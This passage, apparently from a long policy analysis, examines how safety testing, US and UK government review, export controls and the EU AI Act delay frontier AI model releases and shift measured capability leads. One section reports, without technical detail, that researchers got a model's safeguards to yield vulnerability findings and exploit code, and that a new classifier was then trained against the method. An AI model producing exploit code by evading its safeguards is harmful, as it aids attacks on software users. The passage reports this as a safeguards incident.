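| 14-day waiting period | Use of a new model to improve its successors | No |
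| Staff moves | Some research on capabilities | No |

The release pause is therefore the clearest case of a longer delay, but its length is unknown. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the same month as the essay, so the pause either began after that release, did not cover it or had already ended for that model. The classifiers had failed to meet Anthropic's standard, so the pause is also for fixing them, and more testing staff alone would not end it.

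The effect of the pretraining delay on Anthropic's capability lead is disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead and lost the full six weeks, its lead would shrink by almost half. Amodei also wrote that the American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be an eighth to a quarter of such a lead.

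Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, got a much smaller estimate using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In that model, the six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so a run that begins in January can use better methods than one that began in November. But if Anthropic kept the 14-day waiting period throughout a future period of rapid AI-driven progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later.

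In these estimates, Amodei was comparing the delay with the gap between companies, while Lifland was forecasting when AI would become dangerous. Anthropic's next model could arrive six weeks late and still be better than it would have been in the autumn. The delay probably shortens the company's capability lead by between a few days and six weeks, depending on how much its research improves the model in the meantime.

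### Computing power, cost and timing

A company may also hold back a model for reasons unrelated to safety, most obviously a shortage of computing power. Developers need chips to train new models, run experiments and answer customers' questions, and a popular new model can take up a large share of them. If the chips for serving customers are not available until March, a safety test that ends in February does not delay the release.

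A model may also be too expensive to sell. Its developer can then spend months making it more efficient, or train a smaller model to do nearly as well. During that time, the company may already have a model as capable as the one it later releases. Transformer reports that OpenAI aimed for efficiency with GPT-5, which was very cheap for its ability. Cost may also explain part of the delay in releasing Mythos Preview, which is unusually large, although Amodei attributes the delay to cyber safeguards.

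Product work can also delay a release. A coding model needs software that lets it edit files and run programs, and large customers want it to work reliably with their own systems. A company might also hold a model back so that it does not draw customers away from one it has just launched, or release it early because a rival is about to announce something better.

To separate these causes, an analyst would need to know when the model would have come out if it had passed every safety test immediately. An internal launch schedule could show this if it recorded when each part of the work was finished, but public dates and the length of the tests can't. A change in the model's safeguards just before release is weaker evidence that safety caused the delay, because the company may have made it while waiting for chips.

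Release delays of the same length have the same effect on a measured lead, whatever their cause. If staff already have the model, a two-month wait for chips hides as much ability as two months of safety testing. But the cause matters for the claim that testing explains the difference between developers, because if chips were the real constraint, ending the tests would not bring the release forward.

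### Doubts about the stated reason

Safety is also a convenient explanation for a delay, because it sounds better than technical trouble or a shortage of chips and suggests that the company's next model is impressively powerful. A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes raised this doubt about Anthropic's pretraining delay, suggesting that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on their further training. In that case, the announced delay would have slowed its work little.

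The timing has added to the suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown in June, only days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to go public. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) points out that Amodei's November essay came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Amodei had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that favour itself.

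Other LessWrong commenters replied that a false claim would be risky because many employees would know the truth and one might expose it. They also pointed to the staff moves, which are expensive whatever the reason for the pretraining delay. According to Constantin, several of Anthropic's most senior capabilities leads are moving. It is also unclear whether warnings about AI please shareholders. Axios cites a report that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers, though another investor found the warnings credible.

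Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice. That seems a fair starting point for judging these delays. The staff moves make it unlikely that Anthropic's concern is pure pretence, but they don't show that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November.

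People inside the company could check whether the chips meant for pretraining stood idle or went straight to other work. Some outside evaluators might be able to check too, since Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of employees. It is less certain that they could publish the answer. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR says that OpenAI's review did not change any of them.

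## Government testing before release in the United States and the United Kingdom

Government evaluations that take about a week rarely delay a release by much, but in 2026 the American government also began to influence when the public got new models. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and it placed export controls on two Anthropic models that customers were already using. A test, a request to limit a release and a legal restriction affect a hold in different ways, though news reports often fail to distinguish between them.

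### What CAISI and UK AISI test

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

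The tests cover national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that had not yet been released. It therefore knows more than most outsiders about American companies' unreleased models, but its published estimates of China's lag exclude them.

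None of the five companies is Chinese. CAISI does test Chinese models, but usually too late to affect their release. It published its assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, 22 days after Z.ai released the model.

CAISI is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent head and had recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said the administration had asked it to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could let politics influence its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and attention. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its reports on American and other AI systems, which makes it harder to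 learn how long its tests take.

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023. The institute tests the most advanced models for their abilities and risk of misuse, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). As in the United States, developers give it access before release voluntarily, but the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues consider Britain's arrangement more institutionalised than the American one in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Neither institute's agreements let it stop a release.

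### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a new system for frontier models. The system begins with a classified test of a model's cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the test measures only cyber abilities, a model that was dangerous solely because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

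The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before a restricted release to trusted partners, not before the general release. Fortune (2026) describes them as 30 days before "broader release", which makes this stage easy to overlook. The order does not limit how long the restricted stage can last.

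Suppose a developer gives the government 30 days with a model and then limits it to trusted partners for another 30. If the developer's other launch work starts at the same time and takes 42 days, these two periods delay the general release by 60 − 42 = 18 days. If the other work takes 60 days or more, they don't delay it. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider allowing for the government's 30 days in their release schedules.

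An earlier draft would have allowed a longer wait of up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. PBS reports that Trump refused to sign that draft on 21 May, citing the American lead over China. At a pace of 14 ECI points a year, a 90-day delay would hide about 3.5 points of progress, and a 30-day delay about 1.2.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that developers keep control of their release dates and that the government has no veto. Levi and colleagues add that companies face no penalties under the order for not taking part, but may then find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

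The denial applies only to that section of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls against Anthropic.

### The framework that nobody published

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration presented it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August.

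Most of what the public knows comes from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". Companies had been able to suggest changes to a draft, but at the August meeting officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text. Participants were therefore essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

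Trump's AI framework exempts open-weight models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering including them, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework depends on cooperation that Chinese developers have little reason to offer. Any delay the framework causes would therefore affect closed models, most of them American, and shrink their measured lead over open-weight models.

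CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, nevertheless declined to hand over key documents.

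Secrecy may also keep companies from taking part. Semafor reported industry concern that firms that had not been briefed would know too little to volunteer their models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", a criticism that is hard to assess without seeing its text. It is also unclear how long reviews take or which models, if any, have gone through them.

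### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 went through a similar process before the framework existed. The government had been previewing it for about a month when OpenAI released it to about 20 government-approved companies on 26 June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release, but didn't expect to need government approval for each customer.

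The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the limited release on 24 June, according to The Information. That day, he also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

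CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model publicly that Thursday. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the general release to 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking with the administration.

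If OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the request delayed that release by 13 days, which would hide about half an ECI point.

The true delay could be shorter, because OpenAI might have limited access for a few days even without the request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives the company's own reasons for a phased release. The model's abilities had improved markedly, and benchmarks could not capture every way people might misuse them. OpenAI also wanted to find out during the preview whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work.

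The delay could also be longer than 13 days if talks with the government had already pushed back the limited release. The month of previews alone doesn't show that they did, because the government could have looked at the model without adding delay while OpenAI tested its safeguards. OpenAI spent several weeks before the launch attacking those safeguards, including more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated tests (in Nvidia A100 equivalents).

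The thirteen days were probably only a small part of the total time GPT-5.6 was held before release. Pietro Schirano, who runs the software company MagicPath AI, wrote on the release date that he had been testing the model for months. The early versions may have been weaker than the final one, but OpenAI's staff probably had the model at least as early as outside testers did.

The 13-day wait matters mainly in comparisons between American companies. GPT-5.6 reached the public 30 days after Anthropic's Fable 5, and without the wait the gap would have been 17 days. Both figures measure the time between launches, not the time taken to reach equal ability, since some people who tried both models thought Fable 5 was better.

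### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave selected cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

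The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no special danger, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. All the models that Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code.

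Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it was right to focus its comparison on whether the method gave attackers anything new. The company also said that the government did not explain its concern in detail in the directive, which makes the government's side hard to judge.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

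Fable 5's users lost access for 19 days, until 1 July, but the suspension did not lengthen its hold, which had ended with the general release on 9 June. An analyst who mistook 1 July for the release date would date the model 22 days too late and, once another developer matched it, understate Anthropic's lead by the same amount. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) could encourage this mistake because it repeats a report that the government had blocked Anthropic from "releasing" its models to foreign nationals, when Fable 5 had already been public for three days.

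The directive could have slightly reduced Anthropic's capability lead. For 18 days, foreign employees could not use the company's newest models in their work, which may have slowed its research. Any such loss would be a real reduction in the lead, as it would be if training were delayed, so the measured lead would not need to be corrected for it.

Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. It is unclear whether this testing delayed the release. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised government partners earlier access to some future models and their safeguards, which could lengthen such testing.

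### The request to keep models from UK AISI

In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September. According to Stan, a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI.

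There is no evidence that this request delayed a release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before the news broke. If the companies would otherwise have waited for UK AISI's results, skipping its tests could even have shortened the time they held models before release.

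A rule that American agencies always test first could still delay releases if companies also wanted British testing. If CAISI and UK AISI each took a week, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5, testing one after the other instead of at the same time would delay the release by a week, provided the company had no other work to finish before release.

On 11 October, 17 days after the first report, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy. American companies could again give UK AISI early access without going against the White House's wishes.

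### Which delays were safety testing

| Event | What the government did | Dates in 2026 | Days added to the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 previews | Examined the model | About a month before 26 June | Unknown, possibly none |
| GPT-5.6 limited release | Asked OpenAI to wait, and tested further | 26 June to 9 July | Up to 13 |
| Fable 5 withdrawal | Imposed a legal restriction | 12 June to 1 July | None, because the model was already public |
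| UK AISI's access | Asked companies to let US agencies test first | Reported 24 September, reversal reported 11 October | None known |

CAISI's safety testing of GPT-5.6 may not account for the whole 13-day wait. If CAISI finished its tests on 1 July, for example, the last eight days went to something else, such as fixing problems or negotiating. Approving customers one at a time also restricts access to a model but doesn't test it. Testing therefore explains somewhere between zero and 13 days of the wait. To narrow that range, an analyst would need to know when CAISI finished and what OpenAI changed afterwards.

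The withdrawal of Fable 5 was a legal restriction prompted by a weakness in the model's safeguards. Anthropic improved and retested the safeguards during the suspension, but this was not pre-deployment testing because the model was already in use. The September request concerned the order of the tests, and no known release date depended on it.

It is hard to say how voluntary OpenAI's wait was. OpenAI described it as voluntary, and no published order required it. But Altman told staff in a memo quoted by Quartz (2026) that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The request also came less than two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, so OpenAI had reason to worry about the consequences of refusing.

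Officials used conflicting language about government approval. When Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that OpenAI had a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". But Lutnick had said that the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The GPT-5.6 case is best described as a request that OpenAI could legally refuse, though refusing might have hurt the company.

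### Audits and proposed approval rules

The government's role could grow in 2027. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps carry out a voluntary pact from September, which ABC News says Trump presented as self-policing. An audit could delay a model's release if it finds problems that the company decides to fix first.

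Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which Fortune (2026) describes as a bipartisan plan for civilian-led oversight, would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.

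The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could test models during training, which might keep delays short. Under the MONITOR Act, a company with a finished product would have to wait for the regulator's decision, even if its own tests had found nothing wrong.

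## The EU AI Act and delays to release in Europe

European law has led companies to release some models later in the EU than in the United States. These delays don't change a measured lead, because analysts count from a model's first general release anywhere. The EU AI Act can shift a measured lead only if it makes a developer postpone a model's release everywhere.

### What the Act requires

The Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission is reviewing that threshold. Experts who drafted a code of practice for the Act wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed these rules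 would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so this notice should usually be due well before the model is finished. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody reported it. Article 52 sets no waiting period between the notice and the release.

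Article 55 of the Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify how long the tests should take, and a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

### What the Code of Practice adds

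The safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) details what signatories must do before they put a model on the EU market. Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In the table, "release" means release in the EU.

| Step | Deadline | Could it delay the release? |
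|---|---|---|
| Confirm a framework for managing systemic risks | Four weeks after notifying the Commission and two weeks before release | Mainly for a company's first such model |
| Assess the model's risks in full | Before release | Yes, if the tests finish last |
| Have outside experts evaluate the model | Before release, with exceptions | Yes, if they start late |
| Decide whether the risks are acceptable | Before release | Yes, if they are not |
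| Send a safety report to the AI Office | By the release date, or up to 15 business days later | Rarely |

A company can use the extra 15 business days for the report only if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The company must also send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It can therefore submit most of the paperwork after launch.

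The decision about risk could cause a much longer delay. If a company finds the risks unacceptable, it must withhold or restrict the model, improve its safeguards and repeat the assessment. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the Code's limits, so two companies with equally dangerous models could wait different lengths of time.

A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks than the earlier one, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. This exception helps with smaller and cheaper models. Models that clearly advance the frontier will rarely qualify, and their release dates determine the leader's measured lead.

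Companies can also reuse any earlier assessment work that still applies to the finished model. But if a company changes a released model enough to undermine its safety case, it must complete a new assessment before it releases the change.

### Twenty business days

The Code says evaluation teams need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. This applies to the company's own evaluators as well as outside ones.

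Twenty business days is four weeks, but many outside evaluators have had only about one, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. If a company gave them four weeks instead of one, and everything else was ready, the release would come three weeks later. At 14 ECI points a year, the delay would hide about 0.8 points.

The same period can cover several risks, because one team can test whether a model helps with biological weapons while another tests its hacking ability. A company can also start the design and debugging early, so it would lose the full four weeks only if it left all of this work until it had finished everything else.

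A badly prepared company could lose more time. Under the Code, one way to look for outside evaluators is a public call open for 20 business days. If a company opened the call only after finishing its model, and then gave the evaluators another 20 business days, the process would take eight weeks and hide about 2.1 ECI points. Under the Code, though, companies should start the search early, and a company that still can't find qualified evaluators may go ahead without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty.

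### Who has signed and what is binding

The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the main Chinese developers are not on the list.

The Act binds companies that offer these models in the EU whether or not they have signed the Code. A company that doesn't follow the Code must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to activeMind.legal's copy of the Act. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. No company is legally required to allow the 20 business days, but a signatory that allowed only three might have to explain why that was enough.

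The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, explains that a later set of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems but did not change these dates.

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce risks. In serious cases it can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

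Withdrawing a model would not change its original release date, as the suspension of Fable 5 in the United States showed. The new powers are more likely to affect holds through fear of fines, which could make companies test for longer before a launch.

Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with informal discussions about compliance. The Office also has a fairly small staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported in July that it had 145 employees, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. A staff shortage could create a queue if the Office had to approve every model, but the present rules let companies launch while officials are still reading their reports.

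### GovAI's study of European delays

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides the best evidence on past delays. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

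GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases in all. It seems to have counted the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26. It attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Its summary gives no main cause for the remaining three.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text models. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, reached Europe late. It launched elsewhere in late 2024 and was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

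GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. It calls these judgements tentative, and a delay attributed mainly to regulation may have had other causes too. Companies have some reason to blame regulators for delays caused by their own lack of preparation, so the figure of 56 could be too high.

The comparison with Britain gives some support to GovAI's explanation. Britain has kept data protection rules much like the EU's, but companies delayed fewer models there. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models. Language could also explain part of the difference, since a product for Britain can launch in English alone.

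*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, as saying that policymakers should consider release delays when they design AI rules. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act itself had caused delays. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data. The study also came out about a month before the Commission could enforce those rules, so it can't show how companies behave when they face fines.

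Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that the companies had become better at complying with the law and more eager to sell everywhere, and that regulators had made the rules clearer. It also suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access to the best models more than regulation does, citing restricted releases such as Claude Mythos and the American export controls on Anthropic's models.

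### A delay in Europe or a delay everywhere

Anthropic's release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 shows why a European delay usually doesn't affect a measured lead. Europeans got the web app 71 days after Americans did, at a time when the model ranked highest on the ECI. But the model's hold ended with the American release, and an analyst would use that date. European software developers could also use the model from the first day through its API, the interface for building it into other programs.

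Counting from the web app's European launch would date the model 71 days too late. ECI scores were rising by about 8 points a year at the time, so the error would be equivalent to about 1.6 points of progress.

Suppose a model is ready for American customers on 1 March, but the developer needs until 29 March to meet its duties under the EU AI Act. If it launches in the United States on 1 March, before Europe, its measured lead doesn't change. If it launches everywhere on 29 March, it holds the model back 28 days longer, and its measured lead over a rival that didn't wait is 28 days smaller.

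A company loses fewer sales by delaying a launch only in Europe than by delaying it everywhere. If the remaining work is mostly paperwork, the company has good reason to launch elsewhere first, as companies often did under data protection law. However, a single worldwide launch is simpler, and some companies may accept a short wait to get one. Developers of open-weight models have a further reason to wait, because copies of a model can spread to Europe even if its licence excludes Europe.

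If testing for a European release reveals dangerously weak safeguards, the company would probably fix them before launching anywhere, because they are a problem in every country. The Act would lengthen the delay only if the company would otherwise have missed the problem or released the model anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic already tested their models before the Act applied, so much of this delay might have happened without it.

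GovAI's method can't detect a worldwide delay. It compares European release dates with American ones, so a model that reached both markets four weeks late would count as on time. The absence of European delays in early 2026 could mean that the AI Act had no effect on release dates, or that companies were finishing their European compliance work before launching anywhere.

The Act might also delay a model before its hold begins. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company uses only internally may still fall under the Act. This question became more pressing when OpenAI reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can cover a model used in internal processes that are essential to providing a product to others, or that affect people's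 rights in the EU.

If a developer had to finish its risk assessment before staff could use a model, an analyst should treat the wait like a delay in training and not add it back to the developer's measured lead.

### Launches since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Answering these questions takes staff time, but a request for information doesn't stop a company from releasing a model.

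OpenAI and Anthropic gave other reasons for the best-known delays since then, OpenAI's pause on Astra and Anthropic's pause on general releases. Both companies have signed the Code, which would also have required them to deal with unacceptable risks before releasing a model in the EU. European law may therefore have supported decisions the companies already had reasons to make, but their public explanations don't show whether it lengthened the delays.

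An analyst can correct a measured lead without knowing whether the Act caused a delay. If the dates of first internal use and first general release are known, the time between them already includes any worldwide delay the Act caused, so adding a separate allowance for Europe would count that delay twice.

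## Which developers are held longest

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish far more safety testing than Chinese developers do. The leading American companies may therefore hold their models longer, but few developers in either country disclose when staff first used a model. Chinese developers must register services they offer to the public, which could add weeks or months to their holds.

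### Published tests and known dates

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the broadest comparison, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It covers nine developers, five of which answered a survey, and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. For risk assessment, outside experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and the French company Mistral each got an F. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) also found a clear divide between the top three and the rest.

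The table shows what the index found about one leading model from each American and Chinese developer. These grades don't measure time, so the table also shows the shortest hold that the evidence allows. A company's own staff have a model before outsiders do, so two weeks of outside access before release means a hold of at least two weeks.

| Developer and model | Published tests of dangerous abilities or misbehaviour | Outside testing before release | Minimum hold |
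|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Biology, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | UK AISI; length undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Biology, cyber, AI research, misalignment | At least five organisations; longest access two to three weeks | Over two weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Biology, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Three organisations; longest access two to three weeks | Over two weeks |
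| Meta, Muse Spark | Biology, cyber, AI research, misalignment | Eight organisations; length undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Biology, cyber, deception | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None found | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None found | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | A cyber score, but not as a risk test | None, according to Z.ai | Undisclosed |

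The index does not include Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The minimum hold times for OpenAI and Google are also approximate, because evaluators may receive early versions weaker than the released model.

Anthropic had the longest known hold of 2026. Its staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, 105 days before the public first got a comparable model, Fable 5, on 9 June. scaling01 puts the two models about one ECI point apart. But UK AISI had less time with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 than the outside testers with the longest access had with OpenAI's and Google's models. The evidence therefore doesn't support a fixed ranking of the three companies by how long they hold models.

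Developers also differ in when they let outsiders test their models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished after many of its staff had begun using the model, while Meta said its outside testers finished before broad internal use. Within Meta, perhaps only the teams developing Muse Spark had access during these tests. An analyst who dated Meta's first use from the day most staff got the model would leave out the testing period and underestimate how long Meta held the model.

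The leading companies' testing may also take less time than their long system cards suggest. The index found no human uplift trial for any of the nine companies' models, although Anthropic had run such trials on Opus 4.6. Google didn't count Gemini 3.1 Pro as a new flagship under its safety framework, and it referred readers to its Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail on how it tested 3.1 Pro.

### What missing safety reports leave open

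A company may test a model without publishing the results. Z.ai told the institute that the model it released was the version that went through its final safety evaluations, but the company published no details of them.

Developers can also publish reports after releasing a model. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), a study of Chinese open-weight models, notes that DeepSeek published a technical report on its R1 model two days after release. A later, peer-reviewed version included 12 pages on safety. Moonshot AI published its report on Kimi K2, which had a section on safety evaluations, two and a half weeks after releasing the model. Neither model had a published safety report on launch day, but it's unclear how much of the safety testing took place before release.

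Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese developers spend less time on safeguards. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a CAISI evaluation that found DeepSeek's models about 12 times as vulnerable to attack as comparable American ones. This suggests that DeepSeek put less work into safeguards, but the company could still have held its models for months for other reasons.

A shortage of chips may delay some releases, since smaller Chinese developers have less computing power. The shortage matters less for an open-weight release, because other companies can run the model for customers. There is no published estimate of either effect in weeks.

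### Company policy

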